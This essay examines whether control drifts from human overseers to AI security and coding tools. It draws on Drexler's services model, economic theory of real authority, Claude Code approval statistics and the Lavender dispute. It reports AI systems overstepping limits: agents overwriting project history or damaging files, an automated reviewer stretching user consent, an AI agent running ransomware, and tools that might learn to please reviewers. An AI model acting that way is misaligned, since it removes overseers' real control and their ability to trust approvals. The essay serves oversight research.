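# Drift of goal-directedness from human overseers to defensive AI tools

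## Defence by bounded AI services under human direction

Companies and governments already use AI to defend their computer networks. The software watches for intrusions, ranks the warnings and sometimes disconnects an infected machine before anyone has looked at it. Some AI safety researchers would extend this defence to attackers that are themselves AI systems and may be more capable than any human. Under one proposal, many separate AI tools would each do a narrow job, while people would set the goals and priorities and make the important decisions.

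Defence by bounded AI services under human direction could fail if goal-directedness drifts from the human overseers to the tools. A system is goal-directed if it selects actions for their effect on some outcome and would act differently if another action served that outcome better. A chess program is goal-directed, but a smoke alarm is not, because it sounds whether or not that helps. The concern is that the tools gradually take over selecting actions while people keep the right to decide.

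### The services model

Eric Drexler, a researcher with a background in nanotechnology, made this proposal in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) while at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He started from what AI developers were building, a growing stock of services, whereas writers on AI risk had mostly pictured advanced AI as one agent that had its own goal, planned far ahead and was hard to stop. He defines services as "tasks performed to serve a client", where the client may be a person or another program. His standard example is translation, where the system takes text in one language, produces text in another, and is then finished. Even a superb translator, which would need to know a great deal about chemistry, history and human motives, would only turn one string of characters into another.

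A large enough collection of AI services, including some that develop new services, could do whatever people expect of an artificial general intelligence, even if no single system could do everything. Drexler calls such a collection comprehensive AI services.

The safety case depends on the services being bounded. A bounded service has a limited task, time and resources, and in practice limited permissions. A narrow subject is not enough. Drexler recalls a point the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made around 1990: a machine whose goal is to play the best possible game of chess could pursue it by turning every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later generalised this, arguing that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, gathering resources and protecting their goals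 from change. Drexler accepts the argument for goals that reach into the indefinite future but rejects it for tasks that end. For example, a second data centre would not help a translation system with the sentence it is working on now.

He also disputes the common fear of strong optimisation. He argues that if the objective is bounded and penalises resource use and side effects, harder optimisation removes abilities the task does not need, because they incur penalties without helping with the task. He compares this to a race car, which cannot carry a busload of passengers. The argument depends on those penalties.

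Some services are agents. In a 2018 talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said he was inclined to call a system an agent if it is best thought of as directed toward goals and also plans and interacts with the world. A self-driving car meets this definition. He wants to avoid having an agent with an open-ended goal in charge of the other services. The limits on services don't have to be limits on ability. In a later essay, Drexler notes that large, arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of the roles.

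Why not treat the whole collection as one big agent? The usual grounds for doing so come from decision theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions of consistency, there is a function *u* that gives each outcome *o* a number, and the agent chooses the action *a* with the highest expected value:

Σ P(*o* | *a*) · *u*(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*.

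Drexler replies that a single service can satisfy the theorem trivially. A system that acts only once cannot contradict itself, and its *u* may concern only the task it is given. A collection of services is not guaranteed to have a *u*. One service may draft plans while another looks for faults in them, and no standard way exists to combine their opposed objectives. A client can also put a question to one service and then to its rival, which is impossible with a single agent. However, Drexler does not claim that the separation rules out accidents. He writes that there is no sharp boundary between agents and non-agents, and that coupled services might develop risky, unintended agent-like behaviour.

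People direct the AI services. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a recent restatement, Drexler compares this to how institutions run large projects. Competing AI models draft plans, and humans choose among them with the help of AI advisers that identify problems and clarify trade-offs. Specialised systems then carry out parts of the plan, each within a set authority and budget, and monitoring informs the next revision. He expects people to keep the strategic choices even where the need for speed shifts tactical ones to machines.

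### Defence prepared in advance

Drexler applies the model to the problem of a superintelligent agent that does not share human values. He proposes having the defence in place before such an agent arrives. A familiar alternative was to build a well-disposed agent and let it take control of the world, but he thinks people would never agree on its values or trust it with that control, and that powerful states would act to stop the attempt.

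An agent's power depends on what others can already do, so it matters when the agent appears. In Bostrom's sense, an agent has a "superpower" in an area such as hacking or strategic planning only if it far exceeds the rest of civilisation combined. If equally good AI services are already widespread, a new agent may be enormously capable and still have no superpower. Its opponents could also start with far more computing power, intelligence gathering and equipment in the field.

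The plan has four steps. First, AI systems play attackers and defenders in simulations to find out which measures block an attack by a wide margin. These simulations use physical assumptions that favour the attacker and give the defender much larger resources. Second, defenders deploy those measures before any threat appears. Third, continuous surveillance of physical capabilities puts a reliable upper limit on what an untrusted actor could do. Fourth, enforcement uses physical measures to forestall threats. Drexler expects crude versions to be harsh and well-designed ones to be milder.

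This defence does not require anyone to know what the hostile agent wants or how to give a superintelligent agent the right values. It does require that the defending services not collude, and Drexler relies on the structure of the system to prevent this. Collusion is easiest among a few similar actors that deal with each other repeatedly and can see each other's moves. It is much harder among many dissimilar actors that have opposed roles and answer each query with no memory of the last, where a single defector can spoil the deception. Designers would want most of these features anyway, because varied proposers and critics produce better answers.

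Drexler calls the scheme an abstract sketch and leaves aside the politics of putting it in place. He adds that people would probably prefer security systems that are reliable and unobtrusive. That preference is natural, but it creates a slight problem for a scheme that depends on human direction, because operators seldom think about a defence they do not notice.

### One alert through a security operations centre

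The closest working analogue to this scheme is the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Each of its AI tools is a defensive service that does a defined task, such as detecting intrusions, ranking alerts or isolating a machine. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes centres that receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false.

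In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an attacker tries a few common passwords on every account in a company and gets into one that belongs to an accounts clerk.

The first stage is sensing. The sign-in system logs the failed attempts, software on the clerk's laptop logs an unfamiliar script, and the mail server logs a new rule that hides messages from the bank. Any of these events may raise an alert but may also be innocent.

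The next step is integration, which combines separate signals into one picture of what is happening. Older centres collect the logs in one place, match them against fixed rules and leave analysts to make many of the connections. Newer products automate more of this work. For example, Microsoft's automatic attack disruption feature correlates signals from devices, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident. The analyst who opens the incident reads a description, assembled by software, of how the events involving the clerk's account are connected.

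Microsoft offers a triage agent that starts when a supported alert appears, examines the evidence and classifies the alert as a real attack or a false alarm. It closes false alarms itself and leaves real attacks open for an analyst, with a written explanation and a diagram of the steps behind the verdict. An administrator limits the agent by selecting which alert types it handles and giving it an identity with a short list of permissions, mainly to read security data and manage alerts. It can read the content of emails only if it handles email alerts.

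In the clerk's case, the verdict is a real attack, so the case is escalated to a human analyst. The analyst decides whether to disable the account and isolate the laptop, knowing that a mistake would stop the clerk from paying suppliers that afternoon. If the analyst approves these steps, software quickly carries them out from a prepared playbook. Somebody then reviews whether the response was right, restores what can safely go back into use and adjusts the rules. Analysts can also correct the triage agent's verdicts. For email alerts, an authorised user can turn a correction into a lesson that the agent applies to similar cases later.

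The clerk's case had a human in the loop, because nothing happened to the laptop until the analyst approved it. With a human on the loop, the system acts first, and a person watches and can step in or undo the action. Microsoft's attack disruption works this way. Microsoft says it isolates a compromised device within seconds, and only on a high-confidence verdict. The company says it keeps these verdicts at 99% precision, so about 99 of every 100 devices it isolates should be real cases. The analyst finds a summary afterwards and can release the device. Microsoft advises finishing the investigation first, because an early release could let the attacker resume.

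With humans out of the loop, nobody examines the individual case. If the triage agent closes an alert as false, its explanation stays on file, but an analyst may never review the alert. People made their decision earlier, when they chose the alert types and granted the permissions. Approving a class of actions in advance, under stated conditions, is called pre-authorisation.

A single centre can use all three arrangements at once. Mohsin and colleagues propose five levels of autonomy, from manual to fully autonomous, and match each to a human role and to the trust that the task requires. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work. Most of the research it covers concerns tools that either run on their own or inform an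 analyst who then decides. Two-way adaptation between analyst and tool has largely not been achieved.

### The drift argument

Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) contains an early form of the argument. Ngo imagines a chief executive who can no longer improve on one AI system's strategic advice or another's execution of it. The company then has no reason to keep the executive, the narrow systems consolidate into one, and that system may well receive an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo also doubts that bounds would suit a service that allocates work among the others, since it would need broad knowledge of the world and a long time horizon. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that replacing the executive is dangerous and considers this scenario more relevant than other threat models.

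Ngo's executive loses the job. In the drift argument everybody stays at their desk. They keep formal authority, the recognised right to decide, and lose real authority, the actual control over what gets decided. The argument has five premises:

1. A defence made of bounded services lacks a unified AI agent because humans supply the goals and the decisions. The services detect, rank and isolate. People determine what all this is for and choose among the options.
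2. Speed, volume and automation bias can make human approval empty. An attack may leave no time to think, and there may be more alerts than anyone can read. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what the automation misses, despite available evidence to the contrary. Approval turns into rubber-stamping when it no longer depends on whether the proposal is good.
3. Integration and initiative then pass to the tools. Analysts work from a picture that software assembled, and the software starts inquiries and actions without a request for that particular one.
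4. This transfer can amount to goal-directedness in the tools. Together they may come to select what to investigate, what to protect first and whom to lock out, all for the effect on some measure of security. No designer need have built an agent, and each service may still be doing its own defined task.
5. Dependence makes the transfer hard to reverse. Operators are dependent once they can no longer do the task acceptably without the tool. They may still have the right to switch it off, at the price of a network they cannot defend.

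The first premise is narrower than Drexler's own position. His second reason for denying that the services form one agent is that their objectives are separate and sometimes opposed, and empty approval would not by itself change that. The fourth premise makes this an argument about goals. If approval became empty and the tools took over integration and initiative, but no goal-directedness followed, people would have lost control of their defence without any system gaining a direction of its own, and the danger would be uncorrected error. If goal-directedness did follow, the defence could work steadily towards something its owners never chose, such as a low count of open incidents, and adjust its methods when the owners got in the way.

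## When an approval is a decision and when it is a rubber stamp

An empty approval and a real one leave the same entry in the log, so the drift argument needs a way to tell them apart. Economists studied this problem before AI security tools existed, because managers also approve more projects than they can understand. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, developed a theory of how one party can hold formal authority over a decision while another holds real authority. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board, but the board may follow the top executives, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions propose. Real authority over a project may then lie with the division that proposed it.

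### Who decides when the overseer is uninformed

Aghion and Tirole model an overseer who can carry out one project or none, and a subordinate who investigates the projects and recommends one. All the projects look the same at first, and at least one is so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The subordinate has probability *e* of learning what every project is worth, and otherwise learns nothing. The overseer investigates separately and has probability *E* of learning what every project is worth.

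If she learns the values, she picks the project she likes best and can ignore the recommendation. If only the proposer learns them, she accepts the proposal. If neither does, nothing happens. The proposer therefore has real authority with probability

(1 − *E*) × *e*.

Suppose the proposer is a security tool that works out nine cases in ten, so *e* = 0.9. If the analyst can work out eight cases in ten herself, the tool controls 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of the decisions. If she can work out only one in ten, it controls 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of them. In both cases she has the same job description and can overrule any of the tool's proposals.

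In the model, it is rational for her to rubber-stamp a proposal she knows nothing about. Her own favourite project is worth *B* to her, and the proposer's favourite is worth α*B* to her on average, where α is greater than 0 and at most 1. Aghion and Tirole call α congruence, meaning how well the proposer's choices serve her interests. Doing nothing is worth 0, so she does better on average by accepting. She will approve some projects that she would have rejected in favour of another had she known more, but she can't tell which ones.

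How much she investigates is also up to her. Her expected payoff is

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α*B* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is what the investigation costs her in time and effort. She should go on investigating until a little more effort costs as much as it gains, which happens when

(1 − α*e*) × *B* = *g*′(*E*).

The left side shrinks as *e* or α rises, so checking the tool becomes less worthwhile as the tool improves. An analyst who checks less closely after her employer buys a better product isn't necessarily lazy.

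Overload reduces the attention an overseer gives each proposal, because attention becomes harder to give as the total grows. Aghion and Tirole give one overseer *m* proposers and make her disutility depend on her total attention, *mE*. The condition becomes (1 − α*e*) × *B* = *g*′(*mE*). If the tool stays the same, *mE* must too, so *E* falls in proportion as *m* grows. An analyst who can fully investigate 80 proposals out of 100 will still investigate only 80 when there are 800, so her *E* drops from 0.8 to 0.1. This raises the tool's share of the decisions from 0.18 to 0.81, even though nobody has given it new permissions.

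A human subordinate works harder on a proposal when an overloaded boss is unlikely to replace it with a project of her own, and Aghion and Tirole find that the best arrangement always gives the boss somewhat too much to oversee. A detection tool runs the same checks however often an analyst overrules it, so a security centre that overloads its analysts loses control without getting any extra initiative from the tool.

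The argument for accepting proposals blindly depends on α being positive. A human proposer's interests differ from the boss's for reasons such as career prospects or a wish for less work. A security tool's goal may differ from the company's because its designers trained it to miss as few attacks as possible, while the company also wants its suppliers paid. The formula is the same whether ambition or a badly chosen training target causes the gap. If an attacker has tampered with the data the tool reads, the action it ranks highest could be harmful on average, and an analyst who knows nothing about the case should then reject it.

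Even an uninformed overseer has some power. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case where one of the plausible projects would lose money. The overseer can't identify it, but she can withhold her signature until the proposer gives her evidence that the proposed project isn't that one. This works only if she can verify the evidence. For example, an analyst might refuse to isolate any machine until the tool shows her that the payroll system doesn't run on it.

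### Comparing rejections of good and bad proposals

Nobody can read *E* off a screen. What a company can record is which proposals a reviewer approved and, once the facts are in, which of them were bad. This gives a simple test. Take the share of bad proposals that the reviewer rejected and subtract the share of good ones:

*D* = P(reject | bad) − P(reject | good).

If *D* is zero, the reviewer's answer did not depend on whether the proposal was good, which is what rubber-stamping means. The higher *D* is, the more useful the review is.

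Suppose a tool makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are bad. A careful reviewer rejects exactly those 20. A random reviewer also rejects 20, chosen by lottery, and catches 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 bad proposals on average. Both approve 98% of the proposals. The table adds a reviewer who approves everything and one who rejects everything.

| Reviewer | Bad proposals rejected, of 20 | Good proposals rejected, of 980 | Approval rate | *D* |
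|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20 | 0 | 98% | 1 |
| Random | 0.4 on average | 19.6 on average | 98% | 0 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 20 | 980 | 0% | 0 |

None of the proposals approved in the careful review are bad, but 2% of those approved in the random review are, the same share as before the review. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether a review was careful, because a good reviewer of a good tool would approve almost everything, and someone can reject a few proposals without reading any of them.

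The test requires someone to know which proposals were bad. In security, people may not find out for months, or may never find out if a wrongly dismissed attack goes unnoticed. Planting known errors among the proposals avoids this problem, and is one of the practical remedies for rubber-stamping.

### Reliance, pre-authorisation and disuse

A person who approves everything may have good reasons for it. Suppose a centre fully investigates a random sample of the tool's past verdicts and finds one error in 1,000, and the errors are easy to undo. Its analysts then approve verdicts of this kind without reading them. Their *D* is zero on every individual case, but their decision to rely on the tool for this kind of case does depend on evidence. Their reliance is justified as long as they would find out if the error rate rose, and would then stop relying on the tool. If the centre quietly stops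 sampling, the reliance becomes rubber-stamping, even though the analysts behave exactly as before.

With pre-authorisation, the rule shows whether someone made a decision. A company might let software isolate office laptops but not servers, because wrongly isolating a laptop interrupts one person's work for an afternoon, while wrongly isolating a server could stop the business. Whoever wrote that rule thought about which actions were likely to be bad and set conditions to match, whereas a rule that allows everything reflects no such judgment.

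Aghion and Tirole describe a boss who would gain from overruling her subordinates' small decisions but chooses not to, because she wants them to keep taking initiative. They explicitly distinguish this from rubber-stamping, since she knows enough to intervene.

They also consider a subordinate who can start a project without permission, while the boss can stop it afterwards but loses something by doing so. This is close to having a human on the loop. The boss steps in only when she would gain more than she loses, so she leaves some decisions alone even though she disagrees with them. An analyst who releases very few of the machines that software has isolated may think most of the isolations were right. Or she may think many were wrong but find it too much trouble, or too risky, to reverse them.

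Disuse is the last row of the table. Someone who has seen too many false alarms dismisses every alert, and *D* is again zero. In most security centres nothing happens after an alert is dismissed, which helps the attacker. Disuse is therefore a serious failure, but it does not shift control to the tool, because the tool's proposals are not carried out.

### Cases where the record is not enough

If a tool is never wrong, we can't test an analyst's approvals by measuring how often the analyst rejects bad proposals, because there are none. An analyst who studies every case and one who studies none will both approve everything, with the same excellent results. They differ only in what they would do if the tool made a mistake.

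If *e* = 1 and α = 1, then (1 − α*e*) × *B* is zero, and the best amount of checking in the model is none. The tool gets all the real authority, and the overseer loses nothing by it. This is right for one decision by an adviser known to be perfect, but people can only know that an adviser has been right so far. An analyst who has stopped checking has no protection if an update makes the tool worse or an attacker learns to fool it.

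The tool might instead offer a menu of responses. In the case of the accounts clerk whose account an attacker has taken over, it might propose disabling the account, isolating the laptop or doing both. If the analyst thinks hard and reliably turns down the worse options, her *D* could be excellent. But perhaps the best response was to ring the clerk first, and the tool did not list it. The analyst has real authority only over the choice within the menu, while the tool has real authority over what is on it. Aghion and Tirole's model allows for this, because the proposer chooses which of its findings to pass on. Testing how much control the analyst has would mean leaving a good option off the menu and seeing whether she noticed.

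AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools, often ask users to choose between options the agents have proposed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines why Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software, stops work on its own initiative. The most common reason, at 35% of these stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches it had proposed. Users can always type in a different approach, but they have to think of it themselves.

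A reviewer who never refuses may also have no reason to, perhaps because the tool has adapted to her. Aghion and Tirole warn that counting how often bosses overrule subordinates can mislead, since subordinates don't propose what they know will be rejected. Microsoft's triage agent can already apply an analyst's correction to similar email alerts later, so a demanding analyst might reject many verdicts in January and hardly any in June. Her standards would still shape the outcome, so she would have a good deal of real authority while rarely using her veto.

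Her record would look exactly like that of a colleague who had stopped reading the proposals. But if her standards changed, she would start refusing proposals, and the tool's proposals would then change, whereas a change in the colleague's standards would have no effect. Logs can't show this difference because they record only what happened, and real authority depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a tool learns from approvals, it could learn to make good proposals or ones that merely look good to this analyst, and her refusals would become rarer either way.

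### How people approve the actions of coding agents

The largest body of data on repeated approvals comes from coding agents. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user's permission before it runs commands or changes files. Much like security analysts, these users approve or refuse actions that software proposes, often dozens of times a day.

Claude Code users approve nearly all the commands they are asked to review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic takes the higher figure as a sign that many users click without thinking, though it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe. The approval rate alone can't show whether users are paying attention, because a careful reviewer and one who approves at random could both approve 98% of commands.

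The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, so they are capable of refusing. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent is about to do to their project, which makes it easier to judge than a line of shell code. Plans may also deserve rejection more often, or users may reject them over taste.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid professional testers. They used Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with that of a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused even less often late in long sessions because of reviewer fatigue.

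That rejection rate for bad proposals is half of the test. Ordinary users reject 3% of requests, but they are a different group from the testers, so we can't use their rate as the other half and conclude that *D* is about 0.11. The testers may have been less careful because none of their own work was at stake, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Still, when about six in seven people approve a clearly dangerous command, their approval doesn't provide much protection.

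Auto mode, Anthropic's replacement for the permission requests, has a second AI model check each risky action before it happens. In the experiment, it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that humans had approved, while humans stopped only 6 that it let through.

Anthropic published both halves of the test for this automated reviewer. An earlier version blocked 83% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, which makes *D* about 0.83. Fifty-two is a small sample, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in people trusting the feature. Even so, the gap between 89% and 13.6% is very large. The software's approval of these commands was a review, unlike most of the human approvals.

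In most of the automated reviewer's misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had correctly identified the action as dangerous but decided that the user had consented to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a set of proposed code changes, and the agent might then try to overwrite the project's history, which the user had not asked for. When software stretches an approval this way, it makes a decision that the log will credit to a person. Anthropic advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

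Many users had stopped approving actions individually before auto mode arrived. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let certain shell commands run without approval. Five per cent allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a Python program can do nearly everything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off. These settings are technically pre-authorisation, but their conditions are so broad that they exclude almost nothing.

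Some of these users may have concluded, with some reason, that the requests weren't worth reading. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. They describe how an agent might ask to build a program that contains a malicious component. The user sees a routine build command and approves it. The component then reads the user's private login key and changes the machine's settings. Nothing in the request indicated that it would do either.

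In the model, *E* is low here because the request lacks the information the user needs, not because the user is overloaded. Zhong and colleagues collected complaints and security reports, so their work can't show how often this happens. It does show that giving people more time won't make their approvals informative if the request doesn't include what the action will do.

Users who stop approving each step may still be supervising the agent. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it about 750 times. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step in advance to watching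 the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

The reasons for interrupting fit this account fairly well. The most common, at 32%, was to correct the agent or supply missing technical context, although another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories. The Decoder is more sceptical about the same data, noting that experienced users give the agent much more freedom but don't interrupt it much more often. The increase is only four percentage points, and part of it may arise because users who approve every step have less need to interrupt.

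An interruption rate, like an approval rate, doesn't show how well people are judging what they see. Users who interrupt 9% of turns might be catching most of the turns that go wrong, or they might be impatient. Finding out would require comparing how often they interrupt turns that are going badly with how often they interrupt turns that are going well. The data do rule out the simplest version of drift, in which people approve more and pay less attention until they do nothing, because many experienced users gave up approvals but continued to steer.

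### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known accusation of rubber-stamping concerns an attack system, where the approvals were for killing people. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the passage quoted in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check the reasons or the raw intelligence behind them. One officer called the human role a "rubber stamp" and described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* adds that the officers knew the system was wrong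 in about 10% of cases.

The military rejected this in a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It denied using any AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said it is not a list of confirmed targets. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions, and that a separate assessment of expected civilian harm must follow.

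Elliott (2024), a war crimes researcher, argues in *Expedient or Reckless?* that the accounts are easier to reconcile than they look, and notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure. The military's statement describes how the process is supposed to work, while the officers describe what they say happened in the first weeks of the war, so both could be accurate. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the statement is mostly about formal authority and the accusation is about real authority.

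Elliott also argues that the pace of the bombing made careful review implausible. The Israeli air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and Elliott estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any one time. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because ten lawyers working on separate targets would have had nearly 17 minutes for each, and the military had probably examined some of the sites before. Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in the comments that armies don't need a lawyer to review every target, and that Elliott had relied too readily on unnamed sources.

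Elliott cites the Israeli academic Tal Mimran, who says that lawyers and commanders sometimes sent back targets that the software had proposed. If so, the approvals were not automatic at every stage. But a reviewer who decided at random would also reject some proposals. To distinguish real review from random rejection, we would need to know whether the refusals fell mainly on people whom Lavender had wrongly marked, and no published figures show this. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that nobody can fully assess the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection.

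If the officers' account is right, their part of the process was fairly clearly a rubber stamp for male targets. With a 10% error rate, about 100 of every 1,000 recommendations would be wrong. An analyst who checked only that the target was male would catch any women among those 100 but approve every wrongly marked man. The overall *D* would be slightly above zero even though the review would not protect wrongly marked men.

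It is less clear that control drifted to the machine. The officers said the army had given sweeping approval in advance, which looks more like very loose pre-authorisation by commanders than a gradual loss of attention. The experts whom +972 Magazine interviewed afterwards likewise insisted that people had chosen how to use the system and how many civilian deaths to accept. According to the officers' account, as Elliott relays it, a military intelligence unit also set the criteria Lavender used to select people, and widened them in the first weeks of the war. The analysts may have decided almost nothing in their 20 seconds, but other people held much of the control they lacked.

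## Speed pressure and the time left for a human decision

Even a skilled and attentive analyst needs time to judge a case. How much she has depends on the attack and on the defence's own steps:

time for the human = time until harm − time to detect − time to carry out the response.

Suppose the intruder in the accounts clerk example needs 30 minutes to get from the clerk's account to the payroll server. The software needs 8 minutes to gather enough evidence to raise an incident, and 2 minutes to disable the account and isolate the laptop. This leaves the analyst 20 minutes. Reading the incident, checking what the clerk normally does and ringing her about the unfamiliar script takes 12 minutes, so the analyst can finish in time. The table repeats the calculation for a faster intruder, with all other times unchanged.

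| Minutes until harm | Minutes left for the analyst | What she can do before the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | Investigate and ring the clerk |
| 15 | 5 | Read the software's account of the incident |
| 11 | 1 | Read the headline and click |
| 10 | 0 | Nothing |
| 5 | −5 | Nothing, because the intruder finishes before the software raises the incident |

Her checks take 12 minutes and the software's steps take 10, so if an attack takes less than 22 minutes, she has to decide with less information than she would like. If it takes 10 minutes or less, she has no time to decide.

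A defender can try to gain time by detecting attacks sooner, but the software then has less evidence and will raise more false alarms. An attack may also set several deadlines. An intruder might reach a second machine after 10 minutes and start stealing data after 40, so a response that misses the first deadline can still prevent the theft, though it has to isolate more machines.

### How fast intruders move

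Most figures on attackers' speed come from companies that sell protection against fast attacks, including CrowdStrike. In February, CrowdStrike (2026) reported that criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to spread from the first machine they entered to another. The fastest took 27 seconds. By the clerk's figures, the analyst would have 19 minutes left with the average intruder and none with the fastest. In August, CrowdStrike (2026) described a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

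Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then hand their access to a second group, which does the serious damage. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's incident-response business, reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The main reason is that the first group now often installs the second group's malware itself, so the 22 seconds don't measure how soon harm follows. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. In those cases, though, analysts have lost the hours in which they could deal with a minor-looking alert before the more dangerous group arrived.

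Other intruders are slow. Mandiant found that the median time intruders stayed undetected rose from 11 days to 14, largely because of long-running espionage and North Korean IT workers. When someone discovers a spy who has been reading email for two weeks, taking another hour to decide what to do does little further harm. Decisions about repairing software allow less time than that but more than the fastest intrusions do. Of the attacks CrowdStrike observed in the first half of 2026 on flaws with published demonstration code, 88% came within 48 hours of the code's publication. Two days is long enough for managers to meet and decide on an emergency repair, if they don't wait for the next scheduled repair.

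AI is likely to make fast attacks faster. In *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One*, the security practitioners Badlani and Bansal (2026) cite the security company Sysdig's analysis of JadePuffer, a ransomware operation that an AI agent ran from start to finish. When one login attempt failed, the agent found a working alternative in 31 seconds.

Badlani and Bansal argue that the weak point in many security centres is now the delay between an alert and an authorised action. They would let software take any action that is easy to undo and leave the rest to people. How easy an action is to undo depends on the company. Cancelling a password is trivial if the employee automatically gets a new one, but serious if the replacement takes two days. Their rule is sensible, but the only effective response to a fast attack may be hard to undo. If only shutting down a production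 server will stop a five-minute attack, a company that reserves shutdowns for people accepts that some of these attacks will succeed before anyone makes a decision.

### Drexler's division between tactics and strategy

Drexler agrees that people will give up some decisions because of the need for speed. His 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute starts from the premise that competition will push people to let AI systems decide wherever those systems make better decisions than humans, counting both speed and quality. Speed matters most in tactical actions such as steering a vehicle, launching a defensive missile or trading shares, where anyone who insists on deciding personally will tend to lose to someone who lets an AI system decide.

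Drexler thinks strategy is different because a strategic plan guides action over a long period. The stakes are higher, the criteria are often unclear and there is less urgency, so people have the time and a good reason to deliberate. A plan made slowly can still include fast responses. His example is US nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades and which provides for a swift and overwhelming counterstrike.

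His next premise is that a system able to make excellent decisions could suggest excellent options instead. It could do this without ranking them on a single scale, by discarding any option that another one matches on every count and beats on at least one, and letting people choose among the rest. In the clerk's case, the system would offer both isolating her laptop, which disrupts less work, and cutting off her whole department, which stops the intruder more surely. It would discard a third option that disrupts the whole department and protects no better than isolating the laptop.

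Some events may move too fast for leaders to deliberate. Drexler expects that surprises demanding a new strategy at superhuman speed will be rare, particularly if leaders have had superhuman advice beforehand. If one occurs, a leader could scan the menu of options and make a "quick, gut choice". An approved strategy could also allow great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances. He concludes that senior people will probably keep the high-level decisions unless someone forces them out, because each further decision they hand over carries more risk and brings less benefit.

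Some attackers already divide the work this way. Badlani and Bansal describe a campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 targets. People intervened at only four to six important decisions per campaign. No regulator required these attackers to involve people at all, so they presumably thought it was worth the delay. They may also not yet have trusted the AI with those decisions, in which case the arrangement might not last.

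### Tactical choices that add up to a strategy

Drexler's argument is weaker if many tactical decisions can together settle a strategic question. Suppose a company lets a tool isolate any machine that looks infected, and the tool learns from complaints. Sales staff rarely complain when they lose a laptop for an afternoon, but factory managers complain loudly when a production line stops. After a year the tool has isolated 400 sales laptops and three factory machines, and it waits for much stronger evidence before isolating a factory machine. In effect the company has decided to protect its customer data more closely than its production line. Its directors never discussed this priority, and they could not have discovered it by examining any single isolation.

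Drexler would presumably answer that people revise strategies all the time. Directors who saw the yearly totals could change the rule. That is a good answer when the effects build up slowly and somebody adds them up.

Leaving tactical actions to tools and strategy to people works less well when the tactical actions trigger one another. For example, a company's tool might block a supplier's network one evening because of suspicious traffic. The supplier's own tool might treat the block as a sign of trouble and cut the company off in return, stopping deliveries by morning. The directors still control the strategy and can take as long as they like over it, but the two tools' actions have left them with fewer options than they had the previous afternoon.

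### Does a gut choice keep authority with the human?

A person can make a real choice quickly if they have already done the thinking. Suppose a hospital is under cyberattack and its director must shut down either the billing system or the laboratory system. She can answer in three seconds because she decided long ago that test results matter more than invoices. A different director might choose differently, and that would change the outcome.

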